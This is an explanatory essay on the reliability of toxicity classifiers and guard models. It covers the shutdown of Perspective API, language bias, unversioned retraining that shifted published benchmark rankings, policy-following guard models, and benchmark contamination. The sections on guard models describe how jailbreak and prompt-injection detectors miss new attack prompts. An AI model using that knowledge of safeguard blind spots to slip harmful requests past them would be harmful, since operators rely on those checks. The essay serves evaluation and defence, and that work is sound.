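Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw plans to close it at the end of 2026. In response, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. The paper's main concern is construct validity, or whether a tool measures the concept its users think it measures.

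Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) give the same definition in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of how annotators' identities affect their labels. But Hartmann and colleagues found that under Jigsaw's annotation scheme, either condition alone was enough for a toxic label.

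A crude joke between friends that nobody minds is not toxic under the public definition, because it drives no one away, but an annotator following the scheme could label it toxic. A model that learned the annotators' labels perfectly would then flag the joke, and a test set labelled under the same scheme would count the flag as correct. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about many of the 83 papers that evaluated Perspective as a system. When a benchmark's labels came from the same annotation scheme as the training data, a good score showed that the model followed the scheme but did not show whether the scheme captured toxicity.

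The condition about leaving is also questionable in itself. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media feeds after toxic content was removed. The same comment can apparently drive some readers away and keep others engaged.

Perspective's scores are an even worse measure of related concepts. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared the scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. An F1 of 0.33 could mean precision and recall of 33% each, or recall of 100% with precision of 20%.

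This result weakens research that treats toxicity scores as evidence about incivility. Frimer and colleagues (2023) used the scores this way when they reported rising incivility among American politicians on Twitter, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise them for not acknowledging the gap between toxicity and incivility. Because the two concepts differ, the result does not show that Perspective measures toxicity badly. F1 also depends on prevalence, so the figure is not comparable with one from a balanced test set.

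Perspective may be no worse than its competitors. As Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, Jigsaw published far more about its system than most companies do, so critics had more to examine.

### The same content in another language

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than equivalent text in other languages. They scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

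Machine translation might have caused this gap by softening insults, so Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. They found a similar gap, and this test is more convincing because both versions were translations. When they scored about 12,000 Wikipedia summaries that exist in both languages, the German ones again scored higher, with a median of 0.03 compared to 0.01.

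A small difference in median scores can greatly change how many posts are removed at a fixed threshold. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets when scoring the German originals than when scoring their English translations. Across the thresholds that Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was about 430%. The error can also go the other way. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

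A difference in policy is an unlikely explanation, because the content and the public definition stayed the same. A technical fault may be the cause, since a handful of exact values made up more than 10% of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Outsiders cannot settle the cause because Jigsaw did not document who annotated the training data or how. These results also may not describe the service today, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions.

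With newer classifiers that read a written policy, the label may also depend on the policy's language. Pakzad and Nissani wrote English and Farsi versions of a policy for chatbot answers to asylum seekers. They gave three chatbots 30 scenarios in both languages, then had three classifiers judge every answer under both versions of the policy. For the two classifiers that score on a five-point scale, they counted a discrepancy when the scores under the two versions differed by at least two points. For GPT-5-nano, which answers only yes or no, they counted the verdicts that changed between versions.

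| Classifier | Discrepancies when only the policy's language changed |
|---|---|
| Glider | 36% to 53%, depending on the chatbot |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% |
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3.3% |

In one set of 30 English answers from the chatbot Mistral Small, the human annotator found no violations, while GPT-5-nano flagged 11 with the English policy and three with the Farsi one.

FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive than it looks because it gave nearly everything a high score, on average up to 1.2 points above the human annotator's, which left little room for inconsistency. Some of Glider's discrepancies may be random variation, since Pakzad and Nissani ran it only once, whereas they averaged three runs of GPT-5-nano. The human scores all came from one of the study's authors, so there is no second annotator to compare them with.

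For some rules, the correct label can't be determined from the text alone. In one scenario, chatbots were asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan has to appeal. They gave inconsistent answers of around 15 and 30 days, yet FlowJudge called answers factual and fully compliant without being able to check the law. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a follow-up in which 35 conference participants compared classifiers with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case a search exposed a factual error that the classifier without tools had missed, and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline.

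The follow-up drew on a larger set of human evaluations, in which native speakers scored 120 scenario pairs covering English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish-Sorani and Pashto. Mozilla.ai argues that operators should use results like these to write policies for each context and language instead of relying on one general list of harms.

### When the operator supplies the policy

A classifier that takes its policy as an input seems to solve the problem of mismatched policies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this approach "bring your own policy". The refugee charity could add its rule about embassies to the policy and use the classifier at once, without training a new one.

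A classifier can receive a policy without following it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleting only that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched in only 36%. Deleting the whole policy reduced the models' F1 to below 6%, so they were using the text. But DynaGuard seems to have relied on it more as a general sign that something was forbidden than for the particular rule.

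Models also struggle with long or unusual policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether a model can read a full policy and list every rule that a conversation breaks. All the models did worse on its hardest level than on its simplest. Guard models that accept a policy were competitive only on the simplest level, and did badly when rules depended on one another or came from an unfamiliar framework. Checking one rule at a time makes the task simpler but takes more computation.

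OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-safeguard was also demanding. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the labels under all of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 43.2% for GPT-5. A classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The model may therefore do reasonably well on any single policy, but an operator cannot tell from these scores how well it would do on the operator's own policy.

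A classifier's accuracy on one set of policies is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The 4B version of *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for user-defined policies, has an accuracy of 89.3% on one benchmark of such policies and 71.8% on another. Each policy text therefore needs its own test set, with labels that follow that text. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built human-reviewed test sets for ten families of policies on what AI agents may do with their tools. In every violation, the agent uses a tool it is permitted to use, so a classifier has to check how and in what circumstances the agent used it, rather than memorise a list of forbidden tools.

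An operator can relabel existing exchanges for each policy instead of collecting new ones. The most informative exchanges are those whose correct label changes with the policy, like the advice about the embassy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to images. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that always gave an image the same verdict, whatever the policy, would have an ordinary accuracy of 50% on these pairs but a pair score of zero.

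The test set also has to cover the languages the operator's users write in. OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but its *gpt oss safeguard technical report* cautions that they measure how the model performs as a chatbot and do not directly assess how well it classifies content under a supplied policy. A charity that serves Farsi speakers would have to run its own test of how well the model classifies Farsi content.

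## Do scores on public benchmarks carry over to new prompts?

A classifier can score well on a test set, even one with suitable labels, because its training data included the test examples. Much of the evidence developers report comes from the same public benchmarks. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, introduces a guard model and tests how well it classifies prompts on ten of them, including ToxicChat and Aegis. Anyone can download these benchmarks, so their contents can end up in training data.

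A public benchmark score can overstate how well a classifier will do on new prompts for two reasons. First, the training data of the classifier, or of its underlying language model, may have included the test items or close copies of them (contamination), so the classifier may be reproducing memorized answers. Second, the benchmark's harmful items may be easier to detect than those in deployment. Replacing the test items with new ones of the same kind would correct for contamination but not for the difference in difficulty.

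### Guard models on 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on public and newly written prompts. The models included versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The 1,300 public prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests; two collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training); and OpenAssistant, a source of harmless conversations. Young wrote another 145 prompts for the study.

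Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop in the study at 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drops, and argues that evaluators should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise. On that basis, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where new attacks are likely.

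Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. The paper's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared to 10 of the 145 new ones. (Its list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than the totals, apparently because it includes harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the totals leave out.) A program with no training data that never flagged anything would be 38.5% accurate on the public prompts and 6.9% accurate on the new ones, a drop of 32 points.

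Recall avoids this problem. Young gives each model's recall for all harmful prompts together, but the published figures are enough to estimate it roughly for each set. Qwen3Guard, for instance, got 49 of the 145 new prompts right. Depending on how many of the 10 harmless prompts it got right, it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%.

| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
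|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of the drop came from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. But Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points, far more than Young's margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts.

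Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a gap of 38 points, but it caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless ones. A deployer who chose the model with the smallest gap would therefore get almost three times as many false positives, for little or no extra recall. Recall and the false positive rate on new prompts are a better guide than the size of the gap.

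### Memorised, or just easier?

Qwen3Guard's fall in recall is real, but Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination, so the model may not have memorised the public prompts. Young describes the public prompts as explicitly harmful and the new ones as requiring more understanding of context, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. With prompts this different, a guard model that had never seen any benchmark could show the same fall.

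Some of the new prompts are also boundary cases that a guard model's own policy might allow, even though Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa of 0.89).

Prompts from the three public sources varied widely in difficulty. Across all the models, the error rate was 57% on one collection of jailbreaks and 55% on the other, but between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench. Publication alone therefore did not make prompts easy to classify.

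A third set of prompts would help separate the two explanations. These prompts would be new but match the public ones in topic, length, directness and share of harmless items, and they would be labelled under the same policy. The evaluator could check the match by asking people to guess which prompts were public. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the matched prompts, memorised items would explain almost none of its fall, whereas if it caught only a third, differences in style would explain almost none of it.

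The third set would have to be fairly large to reveal a modest effect. The evaluator would need about 700 harmful prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) makes a related comparison using activation probes trained to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some of attacks and some of ordinary text such as emails. One test used new prompts from datasets that were also in the training data. The other left a whole dataset out of training and tested the probe on it, repeating this for each dataset in turn.

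Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.997 on new prompts from datasets they had trained on and 0.912 on prompts from other datasets. On the six datasets with an official test split, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe had not trained on the same dataset. Checking only for copied test items would not reveal the advantage of training on the same dataset, because the test prompts themselves were new.

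A probe can benefit from recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because many datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. In Fomin's collection, every email from the Enron corpus was harmless, so any feature that identifies a text as an Enron email also predicts its label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the model's internal states 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since disabling 14 of them in a related classifier lowered its area under the ROC curve by only 0.1 points.

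### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between test sets. The paper introduces a small detector for jailbreaks and for prompt injection (instructions planted in a prompt to take control of a model) and compares it with other detectors. One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on the paper's own test set of 50 prompts but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, part of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorisation.

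A language model generated the 50 prompts in the first test set, and Neves and colleagues warn that it may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public. A private test set can therefore be contaminated from the start. Another plausible explanation for the detector's zero on JBB-Behaviors is that it was built for prompt injection, while the benchmark consists of plain requests, and the harmful half may have been outside its scope. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests.

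The F1 of zero also depends on the threshold. The detector's ROC area on JBB-Behaviors was 0.600, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. Neves and colleagues present the F1 as the best result over a range of thresholds, but the range cannot have included one low enough to flag every prompt. On a set that is half harmful, flagging every prompt gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

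The same baseline makes GuardNet's own result look weaker. Its F1 was 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.71 on JBB-Behaviors, where it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Each F1 score uses the threshold that worked best on that set, so a threshold fixed in advance could have scored lower but not higher.

Neves and colleagues call JBB-Behaviors a blind test because they consider its prompts new to every detector they compared. Young counts prompts from the same benchmark as public. Whether a test set is new to a model depends on what data the developers trained that model on, and when.

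### What pooling datasets gains and hides

Evaluators sometimes combine several benchmarks to get a broader test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public datasets.

Pooling the four datasets meant that all the models were tested the same way on the same items, which covered more kinds of harm than any one dataset. It also helped with incompatible categories, which *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on another guard model, identifies as an obstacle to detailed comparisons between datasets. Harsh and colleagues sorted the items into eight categories and discarded those that did not fit, which cut the HarmBench dataset from 400 prompts to 103. Most of the leading models caught at least 99% of those 103, so HarmBench alone could hardly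 have ranked them.

But a pooled score depends mostly on the largest dataset. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, supplied 85% of the prompts, including every safe one. This table shows recall for four of the models, with the number of unsafe prompts from each dataset.

| Model | All (43,393) | RealToxicityPrompts (31,583) | BeaverTails (11,553) | StrongREJECT (154) | HarmBench (103) |
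|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 80.1% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 73.0% | 88.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 20.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

Qwen Guard ranked first overall but 11th on StrongREJECT, a set of 154 forbidden requests. Catching all of them would have raised its pooled recall only from 84.0% to 84.1%. Harsh and colleagues warn that models such as GPT-OSS Safeguard miss up to 75% of unsafe content. Most of that model's misses were in RealToxicityPrompts, and it caught more than 80% of the harmful prompts in both StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

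The labels for that dataset came from Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores was above 0.5, so most of the comparison measures agreement with another classifier. Many scores are close to that cut-off, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would change 37,513 labels, more than half, from unsafe to safe. Qwen Guard had the highest recall at every cut-off they tried, but the choice of cut-off affects how much each model appears to miss. The Perspective scores also average the toxicity of each prompt with that of the text that followed it. Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts, so a guard model could be marked wrong because of text it never received.

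The ranking depends on two further choices. Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content, but a program that flagged everything would rank first by recall. Its F1 on this set would be 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Harsh and colleagues also counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would reduce the model's recall to 46.8% and move it from first place to tenth.

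Pooling datasets does not address contamination if they are all public. Harsh and colleagues do not report checking whether their prompts overlap with the data used to train the 14 models.

### Remedies and their costs

A private test set stays out of training data as long as its owner doesn't publish the items or send them to a service that keeps them, but outsiders have to trust the owner's labels. OpenAI reports scores of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 43.6% for the smaller 20b version on its internal test. Without the items, nobody else can tell how much of the error comes from the models and how much from doubtful labels.

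Renewing a test regularly limits the damage when items leak. Young cites LiveBench, a benchmark for language models that adds questions from recent sources every month. A safety test would need new prompts and new labels each time, and in specialised fields this means paying experts again. A new edition may also be harder or easier than the last, so the evaluator has to run at least one unchanged classifier on both editions to tell whether a change in score comes from the classifier or the test.

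Overlap checks take less work, but they require access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Fomin compared the 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, so removing them would not have changed any measure of recall. Comparing meanings as well as exact words can find paraphrases, but someone has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as copies. Other methods look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour, such as assigning unusually high probability to a test item. Young suggests that future work could use these methods to help explain the gap.

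Holding out whole categories tests whether a classifier can recognise a kind of harm it was not trained on. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the probes were 71.1% accurate on two sets of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy fell to 44.6% when both were left out together, because the two sets are similar and training on one had helped the probes classify the other. For jailbreaks, holding out the whole category instead of one dataset at a time lowered accuracy by only one point.

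Each held-out dataset or category requires another training run, which takes minutes for a simple probe but could be prohibitively expensive for a large guard model. Outside evaluators cannot run this test unless they can retrain the model. Developers who can retrain it will normally train the released classifier on all the data, so the held-out results come from similar models rather than the released one.

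## What goes wrong when a classifier changes without a version number?

A test result describes a classifier as it was on the day of the test. If the owner later retrains it under the same name, old and new scores come from two different classifiers, and readers of the published figures may have no way to tell. This happened with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, which researchers used for years to compare language models.

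### How a moderation tool became a measuring instrument

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 for publishers and online platforms. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests using Perspective's scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review posts or let readers filter what they see. The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems.

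The service also suited researchers because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Once enough studies had used it, other researchers adopted it so that their results would be comparable. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how each one used Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to evaluate, usually as a baseline | 83 |
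| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

In 140 of these papers (the second, third and fourth rows), Perspective was a tool for studying or building something else. One of the paper's authors sorted the papers by hand. As a check, a language model also labeled the type of use, and its labels matched the author's for 80% of the papers, but a second look at the disagreements changed only three labels.

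Much of the work on language models used RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of web text mentioned in the previous section. Gehman and colleagues (2020) took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. To test a language model, a researcher has it write 25 continuations of each prompt and scores them with Perspective. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic. The most common measure is expected maximum toxicity, the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.

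These scores are comparable only if Perspective stays the same, but Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly. Some versions had numbers, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity model. But users of the service could not see which version had scored their text or ask for an earlier one. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, where it warned that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice.

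### The same text, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by sending old text back to Perspective. Gehman and colleagues had scored RealToxicityPrompts by September 2020, and 21,744 of its prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023, only 11,676 did. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its own counts give 46%.)

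The scores of the full sentences show how far the scale had moved.

| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A moderator who removed everything that scored above 0.75 would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020. Perspective's scores for threats and "severe toxicity" changed even more than its general toxicity score.

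Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also caught several obscene compound words that the older one had missed. But Pozzobon and colleagues chose these examples because their scores had changed most. Nobody relabelled the other prompts by hand, so the study does not show how much of the overall fall was an improvement.

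### A ranking that changed without new text

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford University benchmark that adds new models over time. Its maintainers scored each model's text with Perspective when they added the model, and kept that score in the table. In April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models with Perspective. HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of continuations that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank.

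Ranks changed more often than values because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 0.107 to 0.090 on toxic prompts and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Its text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but fell three places. Someone choosing between the two by this score would have preferred text-davinci-002 before the rescoring and text-curie-001 after it.

However, the ranks exaggerate the size of the change. The models in the middle of the table were so close together that text-curie-001 gained 12 places when its score improved by 0.017. Cohere's models, which had the lowest toxicity, all stayed in the top ten. The results for the models HELM had added most recently did not change at all, as you would expect if retraining caused the other changes.

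### How a new method can look better for no reason of its own

Papers on reducing toxicity often copy other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of measuring them again. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) did this when it introduced UDDIA, a method that adjusts a small part of a language model as it generates text. It used the same 10,000 prompts as a 2021 paper and took the other methods' scores from that paper. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity was 33.2%, compared to 36.3% for GeDi, one of those methods.

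Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA text a few months after a conference accepted the UDDIA paper, and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the difference.

A drop like this would do little harm if every figure in the table came from the same version of Perspective. But GeDi's score was at least a year older than UDDIA's. The published gain of a new method over an old one is then the sum of two differences:

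published gain = (rival's text, new version − new method's text, new version) + (rival's text, old version − rival's text, new version)

The first bracket is a fair comparison of the two methods. The second measures only how retraining changed the rival's score. Suppose retraining lowered the score of the rival's text from 40% to 30%. A new method that copied the rival's text word for word would score 30% and appear to have cut toxicity by ten percentage points.

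Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) later rescored all the text from several rival methods with one version of the classifier and published the results in *Goodtriever*, a paper about another method for reducing toxicity.

| Method | Published with UDDIA | Rescored with one version |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52.0% | 38% |
| DAPT | 42.8% | 27% |
| GeDi | 36.3% | 24% |
| UDDIA | 33.2% | 24% |

UDDIA's lead over GeDi shrank from 3.1 points to less than one. Some narrowing was expected because all the scores fell, but a proportional fall would have left a lead of about two points. UDDIA stayed ahead on another measure, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic (4%, compared to 6% for GeDi). It may therefore be slightly better than GeDi, but most of its published lead on the first measure arose because the teams had used Perspective at different times.

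Researchers can't correct old tables by subtracting a fixed amount. DAPT's score fell by 16 points and GeDi's by 12, although both original figures came from the same 2021 paper. Retraining the classifier changed its scores more for some kinds of text than for others, and each method produces a different kind of text. The only reliable correction is to score all the text again, which is possible only if someone kept it.

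A single evaluation can also mix versions. Researchers often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many, including HELM's maintainers, took the prompt labels from the 2020 dataset but scored the continuations with the then-current version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic this way than when prompts and continuations were both scored in 2023. The difference was largest for toxic prompts.

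The likely reason is that the old "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts like the one about the football club, which rarely lead to toxic continuations. Moving them to the "non-toxic" group can raise the average of both groups. If continuations of three "toxic" prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and those of two "non-toxic" prompts score 0.2 and 0.1, the averages are 0.70 and 0.15. Moving the prompt whose continuation scored 0.4 raises the averages to 0.85 and 0.23, although no continuation's score has changed.

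### Values, findings and conclusions

Some results based on an old version of Perspective are still correct. Pozzobon and colleagues use Cohen and colleagues' (2018) distinction between reproducing a value (a measured number), a finding (a relationship between numbers) and a conclusion (what someone infers from the findings).

A finding can hold even when every value changes. In the 2021 figures, PPLM hardly reduced the toxicity of GPT-2, the model it was meant to improve (52.0% compared to 52.7%), and the same was true in the newer comparison (38% and 39%). UDDIA's 33.2% failed to reproduce, and so did the finding that UDDIA was about three points less toxic than GeDi.

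Yang and colleagues concluded that UDDIA offered the best trade-off between low toxicity and fluency. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. This measure does not use Perspective. UDDIA's perplexity was 26.9 and GeDi's was 60.0, so UDDIA remains the better choice of the two even if they are equally toxic.

The conclusion is weaker against DExperts, another rival. In the *Goodtriever* comparison, DExperts was less toxic than UDDIA (21% compared to 24%) and almost as fluent, with a perplexity of 27.2 compared to 26.8. In the earlier table, its perplexity was much worse, at 32.4. Retraining Perspective cannot explain this change in fluency. Pozzobon and colleagues had generated new text with DExperts, so a version number for Perspective would have solved only part of the problem.

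If social scientists collect posts over five years and score each year's posts as they arrive, a change in the classifier can look like a change in how people talk. Between 2020 and 2023, Perspective's scores for the same web sentences fell sharply, so a study that scored similar posts each year could have reported a decline in toxicity that never happened. If the researchers instead score all the posts in one week, retraining during the five years cannot create a trend.

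It is unclear how many published results have this fault. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore only text that other researchers had released or, like UDDIA's developers, were willing to share. If nobody kept the text, they recommend assuming that the scores are out of date.

### Why Jigsaw was right to retrain it

A classifier has to change for its mistakes to be fixed. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Perspective's first toxicity model did well on Jigsaw's own test set, but users then found that it flagged harmless comments mentioning an identity. An audit of the training data showed that most comments naming a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model had presumably learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

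Mitchell and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective's model on artificial sentences that differed only in the identity they mentioned. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while the retrained version 5 treated the terms much more equally. Models also need retraining because language changes and people invent new slurs and coded expressions to avoid moderation. Google's technical description of the service invited users to submit corrections "to improve Perspective over time".

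Retraining Perspective without changing a version number suited users such as newspapers, which want the best classifier available today to moderate comments. But it didn't serve researchers who compare this year's language model with last year's, because they need the classifier that scored last year's model, even if it was worse.

Freezing the classifier would have helped only the researcher. If versions are labelled, the newspaper can use the latest one, and the researcher can at least see when two scores are not comparable. Mitchell and colleagues could provide evidence that version 5 was less biased only because they knew which version they were testing.

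A version label costs little to add, and with one, UDDIA's developers would have known whether GeDi's 36.3% came from the version of the classifier they were using. Rescoring old text requires more than a label, because the owner must also keep the old version running, which costs money.

### One classifier to filter the data and grade the model

Developers including Google and DeepMind also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data, and those models were later graded with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one classifier for both filtering and grading hides its errors.

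Suppose developers use Perspective, which flags African-American English too often, to filter training data that contains 1,000 harmless posts in that dialect. If it wrongly flags 300 of them, the filter removes those posts and the model learns less about the dialect. When the developers later use Perspective to score the model's output, it also penalises harmless sentences in the dialect, so a model that has learned to avoid the dialect gets a better toxicity score than one that uses it well. Checking the output with human graders, or with a classifier that has different faults, might reveal the mistake.

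The same thing can happen when researchers train a new classifier on Perspective's labels and then test it against Perspective, because the new classifier gets credit for copying Perspective's errors.

Without version numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the same version of a classifier filtered the training data and graded the model. If a later version did the grading, it may have corrected some of the filter's mistakes, but the text the filter wrongly deleted would still be missing from the training data.

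The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative and comes from reviewing the literature. Measuring the effect would require training similar models on data filtered in different ways and grading them all with human labels.

### What nobody can check after 31 December 2026

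Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. It explains that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen now that AI is more capable, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Until then, researchers can repair an old comparison by sending all the text to Perspective again within a short period. After the closure, nobody will be able to do that, or to score a new language model's output for comparison with an old one's. Researchers will also be unable to test for bias against a group or a language by changing one word in a sentence and seeing how the score responds. They will be able to check a published score only if an archive contains the same text.

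Hartmann and colleagues have built such an archive. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they submitted 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive contains the time of the request and six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat.

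The archive can replace Perspective for some purposes:

| Task after the closure | Possible with the archive? |
|---|---|
| Look up a 2026 score for a text in one of the 77 datasets | Yes |
| Apply a different threshold to those texts | Yes |
| Compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts | Yes, if the text is still available |
| Score text that is not in the archive | No |
| Find out what an earlier version would have scored | Only where someone saved the earlier score |
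| Test how a small edit changes a score | Only if both versions of the text are in the archive |

The archive leaves out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences and access rules. Users have to retrieve them from the original sources, and some social media posts may no longer exist. Jigsaw could also have retrained the model during the three months of scoring. Because Perspective does not report its version, the archive's closest substitute for a version number is the time of each request.

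Researchers now have scores for RealToxicityPrompts from 2020, 2023 and 2026. They can use these to study how the classifier changed even after it shuts down, but they cannot explain the changes without Jigsaw's records. Hartmann and colleagues have asked the company to release its model versions and annotation guidelines before the closure.

If HELM's maintainers want to add models to their toxicity ranking, they will need another classifier and will have to rescore the existing models' text with it. The closure also affects tools that call Perspective automatically, such as garak, a program for testing language models. Several of garak's detectors need a Perspective account to work.

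### Other moderation services and language models as judges

Some users are replacing Perspective with services that could cause the same problem. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have recommended that customers switch to a plugin that uses general language models. If the company that runs the model updates it, the forum's moderation may change too.

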